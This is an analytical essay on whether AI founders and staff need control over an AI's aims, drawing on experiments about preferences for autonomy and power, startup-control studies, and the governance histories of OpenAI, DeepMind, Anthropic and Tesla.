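A bet on a quiz question affects only the person who makes it, but a boss's choice of project also affects what the subordinate earns. People might therefore value the right to decide because they like running their own affairs, or because they like deciding things for others. The distinction matters for the incentive argument because control over an AI's aims is mostly power over others. A founder who wants autonomy may be content with a secure job and freedom in research.

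Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured how much 1,422 people online valued choosing for its own sake. They had each person choose repeatedly between two lotteries, adjusting one until the person liked both equally. They then asked what the person would pay to pick between those two lotteries instead of letting a stranger pick. Since the person liked both equally and the choice affected nobody else, any payment had to come from wanting to choose. On average, the pleasure of choosing made up 5.2 percent of the decision's total value to people. About 54 percent would pay to choose for themselves, 19 percent were indifferent, and 27 percent would pay to have someone else choose.

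When a coin toss replaced the stranger, the average payment fell by half. People evidently minded another person deciding for them more than losing the choice itself. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes a similar result by Neri and Rommeswinkel, whose subjects preferred that others not affect their earnings. It also cites research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who refuse to rely on an algorithm that forecasts better than they do. These people become willing to use it if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

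Many founders may get much of what they want from control if they are protected from interference and have some real influence. A fixed term as chief executive or a veto over a few decisions might satisfy them as much as a permanent majority would.

Some people do want power, however. Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman reported in 2020 that a substantial fraction of their subjects would accept less money to decide what someone else earned, with no other benefit to themselves. A founder with this taste might well hold out for control over an AI's aims. But the people who would live under that control have more reason to worry about this motive than any other, and a founder could hardly use it to justify the control to Cohen's low-paid listener.

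### What entrepreneurs earn

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence that people give up income for independence comes from the earnings of the self-employed. Barton Hamilton found in 2000 that Americans who had run their own business for ten years typically earned 35 percent less than they could have expected in a job. He suggested they might be accepting lower earnings to be their own boss, though he could not test this with his data.

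Later work has reduced the estimated gap. Hurst, Li and Pugsley estimated that self-employed people leave out about a quarter of their income when they answer household surveys. If someone who could earn 100 in a job reports 65 from a business, their true income would then be about 87, and the gap would be 13 percent instead of 35. In 2017, Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein separated people who had incorporated their businesses from the rest of the self-employed, who include many tradespeople working alone. They found that people tended to earn noticeably more after starting an incorporated business. Founders of technology companies belong in the incorporated group, so Hamilton's average is probably weak evidence about them.

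In 2002, Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found a similar puzzle in investment returns. Business owners often put most of their wealth into a single private company, which is very risky, yet private companies as a group had returned no more than the stock market. Owners might have accepted the risk for the sake of control. But Katya Kartashova extended the data in 2014 and found that private companies had done much better than public ones between 1999 and 2007, so the puzzle may have depended on the years the first study covered.

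Robert Hall and Susan Woodward studied entrepreneurs with venture capital backing, a group much closer to AI founders. They reported in 2010 that these founders made an average of $5.8 million from their shares, but that almost three quarters made nothing. For a cautious person with modest savings, such a gamble is worth barely more than an ordinary salary. The founders may have taken it because they loved the work, wanted to be in charge or overestimated their chances, and earnings data alone cannot show which.

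### Founders who stay in charge

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, measured control directly, using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science startups between 2005 and 2012. A startup scored one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if insiders held most of the board seats. Wasserman reports that each point was associated with a 17.1 to 22.0 percent lower valuation, but his coefficients imply a reduction of about 15 to 18 percent. The larger figures are the increase in valuation associated with giving up a point of control.

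His explanation is that founders need investors and experienced managers to make a company valuable, and that these people ask for board seats and sometimes for a new chief executive. A founder who refuses keeps more control over a smaller company. The pattern was about as strong in industries that need little capital as in those that need a lot, but it did not appear in companies two years old or younger.

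Many of the startups answered the survey more than once, so Wasserman could follow the same company over time instead of comparing good companies with bad ones. This rules out some other explanations but not all. A startup whose prospects suddenly improve may attract investors who then demand control, so the rising value would cause the founder's loss of control. Ritter's figures on listed technology companies, where founders with extra votes have presided over high returns, suggest that the most successful founders can avoid the trade-off. Wasserman measured the value of the whole company, not the founder's stake, so his results don't show how much money any founder gave up.

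The results suggest that outside investors have a financial reason to want founders to step back. If so, founders who insist on control may slow their company's progress, because a company with less money and fewer experienced managers is likely to build its AI more slowly or less well. In those companies, control would have the opposite effect to the one described in step 2 of the incentive argument.

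Most founders who accept venture capital lose control. Bernard Black and Ronald Gilson proposed that founders tolerate this because they can hope to regain control when the company lists on the stock market and the venture investors sell. *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms that Go Public?* tests this theory on more than 18,000 American startups that first raised venture capital between 1990 and 2012. In almost 60 percent of those that listed, the founder was no longer chief executive by the time of the listing. At the time of the first investment, a founder had about a 0.4 percent chance of taking the company public and then keeping both the chief executive job and voting control for three years.

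Anthropic's co-founders, who gained a majority of votes at their listing, are therefore very unusual. Thousands of other founders started companies and took investors' money with about a 1 in 250 chance of keeping lasting control. Some surely thought their chances were much better, and the data leave out people who refused venture capital. Even so, it would be hard to explain so many startups if founders generally refused to build anything they could not expect to control for good.

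### What buyers pay for control

When a large shareholder sells a controlling stake in a company, the buyer often pays more per share than the market price. In a 2004 paper, Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales used 393 such sales in 39 countries to estimate what control is worth. They measured the extra payment as a percentage of the company's total share value, so a 40 percent stake sold for 20 percent above the market price counts as 8 percent. The average was 14 percent, with national averages from −4 to 65 percent.

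Little of this extra payment can reflect a taste for being in charge. Many buyers are other companies, which expect to make money from the purchase, and the extra payment was smaller in countries that protected outside shareholders better. In the United States it averaged only about 1 percent. The most likely explanation is that control is worth most where the law lets its owner take money from the other shareholders. In 2010, Rui Albuquerque and Enrique Schroth included American sales below the market price in their model and concluded that the benefits of control there were larger than such a low average suggests. But their estimate, too, doesn't separate financial gain from any pleasure in running the company.

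### How much profit would replace control

The laboratory results allow a rough estimate of what control is worth in money. Suppose a founder controls a startup worth $50 million and owns 20 percent of it, a stake worth $10 million. The table shows how large the stake would have to be for the founder to give up control, if the founder valued control as much as the participants in each experiment did.

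| Whose taste for control the founder shares | Stake needed without control | Extra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average person in Freundt and colleagues' study | $10.5 million | $0.5 million |
| The average person in Owens and colleagues' study | $10.9 to $11.8 million | $0.9 to $1.8 million |
| The average person in Bartling and colleagues' study | $11.7 million | $1.7 million |
| The 18 people who clearly paid for control in the 2012 working paper | $16.0 million | $6.0 million |

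Investors would need to give a founder with an average taste for control at most another 3.5 percent of the company to make up the difference. They might hardly need to give any, because if giving up one point of control raised the company's value by 17 percent, as Wasserman's lower estimate implies, the founder's 20 percent would already be worth $11.7 million. New investors and managers would usually want some of those shares, though. The last row may be a better guide to founders, since people who love being in charge are more likely to start companies. Buying control from such a founder would cost 12 percent of the company, which is expensive but possible.

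By the same calculation, compensating someone for giving up control looks even easier at a leading AI company. An Anthropic co-founder with $20 billion in shares and a 15 percent premium would want another $3.5 billion to give up control, about a quarter of 1 percent of the company's value at its listing. But results from a $20 quiz prize may not carry over to $20 billion. Another $3.5 billion may mean almost nothing to someone who is that rich and has promised to give most of it away, and a say over transformative AI may matter more to them than anything they could buy. No realistic profit share would replace control for a founder who felt this way, and no experiment so far has tested anything similar.

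A founder who strongly wants control might still work without it. Suppose a founder is offered a $10 million stake without control and would value the same stake with control at $11.8 million. If the founder's best alternative is worth $6 million, they will accept either offer. Control would change the decision only if the alternative were worth between $10 million and $11.8 million. Whether a founder would work without control therefore depends on what else they could do, which none of these experiments measured.

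For a talented AI founder, the best alternative may be to start another AI company and keep control of that one. Lew Cirne, one of Wasserman's examples, founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of its five board seats. The board replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could never have created so much value himself, but he regretted the decisions that led to his removal. At his next company, New Relic, he funded the company himself for as long as he could and kept control of the board, even though this slowed the company's growth.

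## What founders and staff of mission-driven labs have asked for

Lew Cirne wanted to run his own software company. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted to make powerful AI go well for everyone, so they set up mission-driven labs, which are AI developers whose founding documents put a public purpose above or beside profit. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to turn their company into something similar. Of all builders, these people should be the most willing to work without a fortune or without control.

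### What OpenAI's first researchers gave up

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and pay its researchers like startup employees if they succeeded. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* reproduces the email from the court record.

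OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so nobody could own shares in it. In his draft of the launch statement, Musk wrote that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". In the published version, which appears in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, that sentence describes the work as difficult and doesn't mention pay. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and added some Y Combinator stock. Two months later Greg Brockman, one of the founders, sent Musk a list of what rivals were paying.

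| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | What the researcher did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, perhaps negotiable to $300,000 | Helped found OpenAI |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook, in a verbal offer | Helped found OpenAI |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google | Joined OpenAI in 2016, returned to Google in 2017 |
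| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook | Stayed at Facebook, joined OpenAI years later |

On these figures, Schulman gave up little or nothing, while Zaremba turned down more than four times OpenAI's salary. Musk told Brockman to offer more if necessary, and OpenAI's 2016 tax return shows that it paid its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, about $1.9 million. So a nonprofit could hire some of the world's best researchers without giving them shares, but doing so was expensive.

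### The fight over a for-profit OpenAI

By mid-2017 Brockman and Sutskever had concluded that artificial general intelligence would take billions of dollars of computing power. Musk agreed that OpenAI needed a company that could accept investors' money, and the founders began negotiating over who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails during its legal battle with Musk. The company chose which ones to release, but they include Musk's terms in his own words.

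Musk wanted between 50 and 60 percent of the shares, according to Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, and he wanted to be chief executive. In September he proposed appointing four directors himself and giving the other three founders three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him 25 percent of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level.

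But under the same proposal, all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new director, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four directors could have kept the board at seven, and his share of the seats at 57 percent, indefinitely. Altman later testified that Musk would not sign a contract to make his control temporary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

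On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman backed out. They told Musk they would happily give up shares and control, and even make themselves easy to fire, to work with him, but they objected to a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also admitted they had not raised their concerns about control earlier because they were thinking about the money they might make within two or three years. The prospect of profit rights had nearly led them to let someone else have control.

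Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to stay. In early 2018 he proposed folding it into Tesla, the team refused, and he left. That December he said OpenAI had zero chance of mattering without a dramatic change in its resources. It released ChatGPT four years later, with Microsoft's money in place of his. So Musk's refusal to continue without control did not stop the work, and agreeing to his terms might have driven away two people the project badly needed. Defenders of the incentive argument tend to treat builders as a group, but rewarding one founder with control can lead another to leave.

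Musk seems to have had several motives. OpenAI recalls in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, that he said he had been burned before by not having full control, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI. Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) that Altman told the court much the same about the children. OpenAI and Altman had strong reason to choose the most damaging details. But Musk himself had written in April 2016 that AI should be "not controlled by any one company or person", and seventeen months later he asked for a majority.

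Brockman's motives were mixed too. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes his journal from that September: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Newsday (2026) reported that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion by 2026, though he told the court he had invested none of his own money.

In November 2017, Brockman privately ranked his options. His first choice was a for-profit company with a suitable control structure, his second was a well-funded nonprofit, and his third was quitting to start something new. The ranking is unusually good evidence of what he wanted, because he wasn't bargaining with anyone when he wrote it. He wanted to be rich, but he would have gone on building AI at a nonprofit that could never make him rich, and his list didn't include leaving the AI unbuilt.

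Altman says he owns no stake in OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026). He was already wealthy from other investments, so he could afford to go without. He did want to lead, and in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told him they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him.

Musk later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. He asked the court to remove them both and to award more than $130 billion, which he wanted to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. In May 2026 an advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal because the jury "never actually ruled on the merits", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026). He is right that the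 court did not decide whether the founders had broken a promise to him.

### Musk's quarter of Tesla

In his January 2024 post demanding more of Tesla's votes, Musk returned to the figure of 25 percent. No other leading founder has so openly asked for control instead of money. In October 2025 he told investors that he wouldn't spend what he earned from a proposed pay award, and that he wanted a "strong influence" over the "robot army" Tesla might build.

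Shareholders approved the award the next month with more than 75 percent of the vote. It could raise Musk's stake to about 25 percent if Tesla meets a series of targets, including a market value of $8.5 trillion. But Tesla's shares carry profit rights as well as votes, so the award could also bring him as much as $1 trillion, and it is unknown whether he would have accepted the votes alone.

Musk's actions are weaker evidence for the necessity premise than his statements. In 2022 he sold more than $20 billion of Tesla stock, largely to buy Twitter, giving up votes he later called essential. Tesla kept developing robots and self-driving software under him for nearly two years after his post, while he waited for the larger stake. He had already founded a separate AI company, xAI, in 2023. He kept building AI, though having too few votes may have affected where he did that work and how much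 attention he gave Tesla.

### DeepMind without independence

DeepMind's founders asked for control over their AI's aims and didn't get it. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, one of their conditions was that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. They then spent years negotiating for more independence. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the founders had suggested a nonprofit legal structure because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google, which was paying for DeepMind's large losses, ended the talks in 2021.

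Demis Hassabis stayed at DeepMind and led it for another five years, during which it built the Gemini models and he shared a Nobel prize for predicting protein structures. His career is about as clear a counterexample as one person's can be to the claim that founders won't build transformative AI without the final say over its aims.

Hassabis may have stayed because his alternatives were poor. Starting again would have meant leaving his staff and Google's computers. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that an independent lab could raise enough money, though with difficulty. He also had considerable freedom to run DeepMind's research. When he stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026 to concentrate on science (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026), some engineers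 feared that the "firewall" between DeepMind and its parent was failing. Google told Fortune that DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). His career therefore fits the experiments in which people cared more about freedom from interference than about power over others.

Hassabis told Mallaby, "Power is not for me an interest in and of itself." The Wire's review, *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don’t Know What They Are*, pairs this statement with how he quietly eased out his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman.

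The condition about military use did not last. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons, and then resigned. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, which covers Turner's account, calls the sale a cautionary tale. Founders who say they need votes to protect a mission can reasonably cite this case, because Hassabis relied on a promise and had no vote to enforce it after he sold the company.

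### Anthropic's founders: giving away shares and keeping votes

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. At the offering price, each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The pledge suggests that the last $16 billion did little to motivate them to build Claude, though it doesn't show that they would have done it for a salary. They also get to choose which causes receive the combined total of about $112 billion, which is itself a kind of influence.

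The founders have kept the special share that gives them a majority of votes. Control may be what they really want, since someone with $4 billion can already buy almost anything else. Or they may want control in order to protect the mission. Giving away ordinary shares would normally mean giving away votes, perhaps to investors who would cut safety work to raise profits. The special share lets the founders give away ordinary shares without taking that risk.

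The terms of the share partly support each reading. No founder holds it alone, and it lapses if fewer than three of them remain, so nobody can leave it to their children. A trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. But the share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. According to Lichtenberg, its four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

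If the founders wanted control purely as a safeguard, they could have given the special share to the trust and appointed more people who study AI risk. They might answer that the trust is new and that relying on it before it has been through a crisis would be reckless. That is a sensible reason to wait, but also to say when and how they will hand over control. At present the trust gains full control only as founders leave.

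The founders' motives are probably mixed. Their votes have the same effect whatever the motive, but the motive matters for the incentive argument. If founders want control as a reward, step 2 may be true of them, and the public has to decide whether to give them that reward. If they want it in order to protect the mission, the public can ask whether somebody else could protect it equally well.

### "If we don't control it, someone worse will"

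Altman started OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be the first to build transformative AI. Musk joined him partly because he dreaded what he called, in 2016, DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever and Brockman shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship, and then saw the same danger in Musk. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely, and Musk founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best researchers together in one careful team.

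Some of these people may have been right about their rivals, but they can't all have been right that their own lab was the most trustworthy. A founder who notices this should be much less confident of that claim, unless they have evidence the others couldn't also offer.

A founder who makes this argument also concedes that the AI would exist without them. Their contribution to the public is the difference in value between their AI and a rival's, multiplied by their chance of getting there first, minus any danger they add by joining the race. Suppose a safe AI is worth 60 units to the public if the careful founder controls it and 40 if a rival does, and the founder has a one in four chance of winning. Joining raises the average value of a safe AI from 40 to 45. If it also raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 20 percent, the public can expect 36 units whether or not the founder joins. The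 founder should join if the increase in risk is smaller than this and stay out if it is larger.

Even when joining is worthwhile, someone other than the founder could hold the votes, and Brockman once had the government in mind. In July 2017 he sketched a path for OpenAI from a nonprofit to a for-profit and then to a "government project", with question marks in place of a date.

### Whether a board could hold control instead

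OpenAI had already given control to a nonprofit board rather than to its founders and investors when the board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Helen Toner, then a director, later testified that the board acted because of "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever, also a director, had written a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying", and the board existed to deal with this kind of situation.

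Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her board seat.

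"The board did have all of the power there," Altman said two months later, as quoted in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024). Legally, he was right, but the board had the same problem with almost the whole staff that Hart's lender had with the manager, because neither could control people whose departure would make the project worthless.

The board was partly responsible for its own weakness. Staff complained that it never clearly explained why it had dismissed Altman. It also had only one powerful tool, and using it put every employee's shares at risk. A trust or foundation might do better with narrower powers, such as a right to block a model release or a military contract. It could overrule the company's leaders without threatening to destroy the company, and staff would have less reason to revolt.

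Another advantage of a public body is that researchers who disliked a safety rule couldn't escape it by changing employers within the same country. The employees' threat was credible because they could take the same work to Microsoft, but a law would bind Microsoft too. However, Turner resigned over something a government wanted to do with AI. If a public body had the final say, courts and a legislature would need the power to restrain it, as they would a founder.

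### What the staff wanted in 2023

Altman took the letter as proof of commitment to the mission. He pointed out that if nearly everyone had resigned, it "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many employees was most of their wealth. Willingness to give up a fortune to work under particular leaders would be strong evidence that staff care who has control.

But the staff also stood to lose a lot of money if Altman stayed away. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. They hadn't yet sent the money, and Shontell's *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Shontell had also heard that one of the venture capital firms helped draft the letter. Thrive was pressing ahead, assuming it could lure Altman back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI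 staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

Suppose an employee's shares are worth $2 million if Altman returns and $200,000 if he doesn't, and the letter raises the chance of his return from 30 to 80 percent. Their expected value then rises from $740,000 to $1.64 million. An employee who cared only about money would want the letter to succeed, and so would one who cared only about the mission and trusted Altman with it, so a signature isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

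Some staff later described the threat as something of a bluff, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which draws on a Business Insider report. Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* adds that some felt pressure to sign. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* noted that if Altman came back, nobody would want to be on the short list of people who hadn't asked for him. Since 97 percent of the workforce signed, the last few hundred signatures are very weak evidence of what those people wanted.

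### Pay, missions and resignations

Economists have better evidence on whether people accept lower pay for work they believe in. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists received as they finished their training. Employers that let them publish their research offered about 25 percent less than employers that didn't. Because the study compared offers made to the same person, the result isn't skewed by any tendency for abler scientists to get both more freedom and more money. These scientists gave up pay for professional freedom rather than for a say in running the company.

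In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak explained why an employer with a mission can pay less. Suppose a researcher dislikes hard work as much as losing $50, and hard work raises a project's chance of success by 50 percentage points. Someone who cares only about money will work hard for a bonus of $100 on success. Someone who values success itself at $60 needs a bonus of only $40. If the employer then changes its mission, and that researcher now values success at $20, the bonus has to double to $80.

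This suggests a more modest version of the necessity premise for staff. They need to believe in the mission, and who has control affects whether they do, but they don't need control themselves. A founder's voting control might reassure them, but a trust or a public body they respected might too. A founder they distrusted would have to pay them more.

Recent evidence fits this fairly well, though it is hard to interpret. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. That summer Meta offered some researchers at rival labs very large sums. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that many of his staff had turned Meta down and that he wouldn't match individual offers. Tulloch, who had hesitated over a pay cut in 2016,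 refused a package from Meta that the Wall Street Journal put at up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta disputed. Two months after that report, Tulloch joined Meta.

Employees who turned down Meta did not always make a financial sacrifice. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026. Shares held over that period grew to roughly 24 times their value, before accounting for the new shares the company issued. Employees who stayed got the same financial reward whether they were motivated by the mission or by money.

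Resignations are more revealing when they involve a sacrifice. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. Turner resigned from Google in 2026. All three objected to what the people in charge were doing, and none made the news by asking for votes.

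Three people are a tiny sample, and the labs' staff are unusual. Anyone who joined a nonprofit AI lab in 2015 had already shown more interest in its mission than most engineers have. In 2018, Brockman planned to expand OpenAI from about 40 people to 900 within a few years, and a lab that hires on that scale can't count on everyone to share the founders' ideals. Many of the early staff have also become rich, so they can afford to turn down money or resign on principle when a new graduate with debts can't.

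OpenAI's first two years are the best guide to what founders and staff of mission-driven labs want before they are rich, because the lab had no shares of its own to offer and its researchers had no votes. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk why people were leaving. "We lose people on comp currently," he wrote, "but pretty much only on comp."
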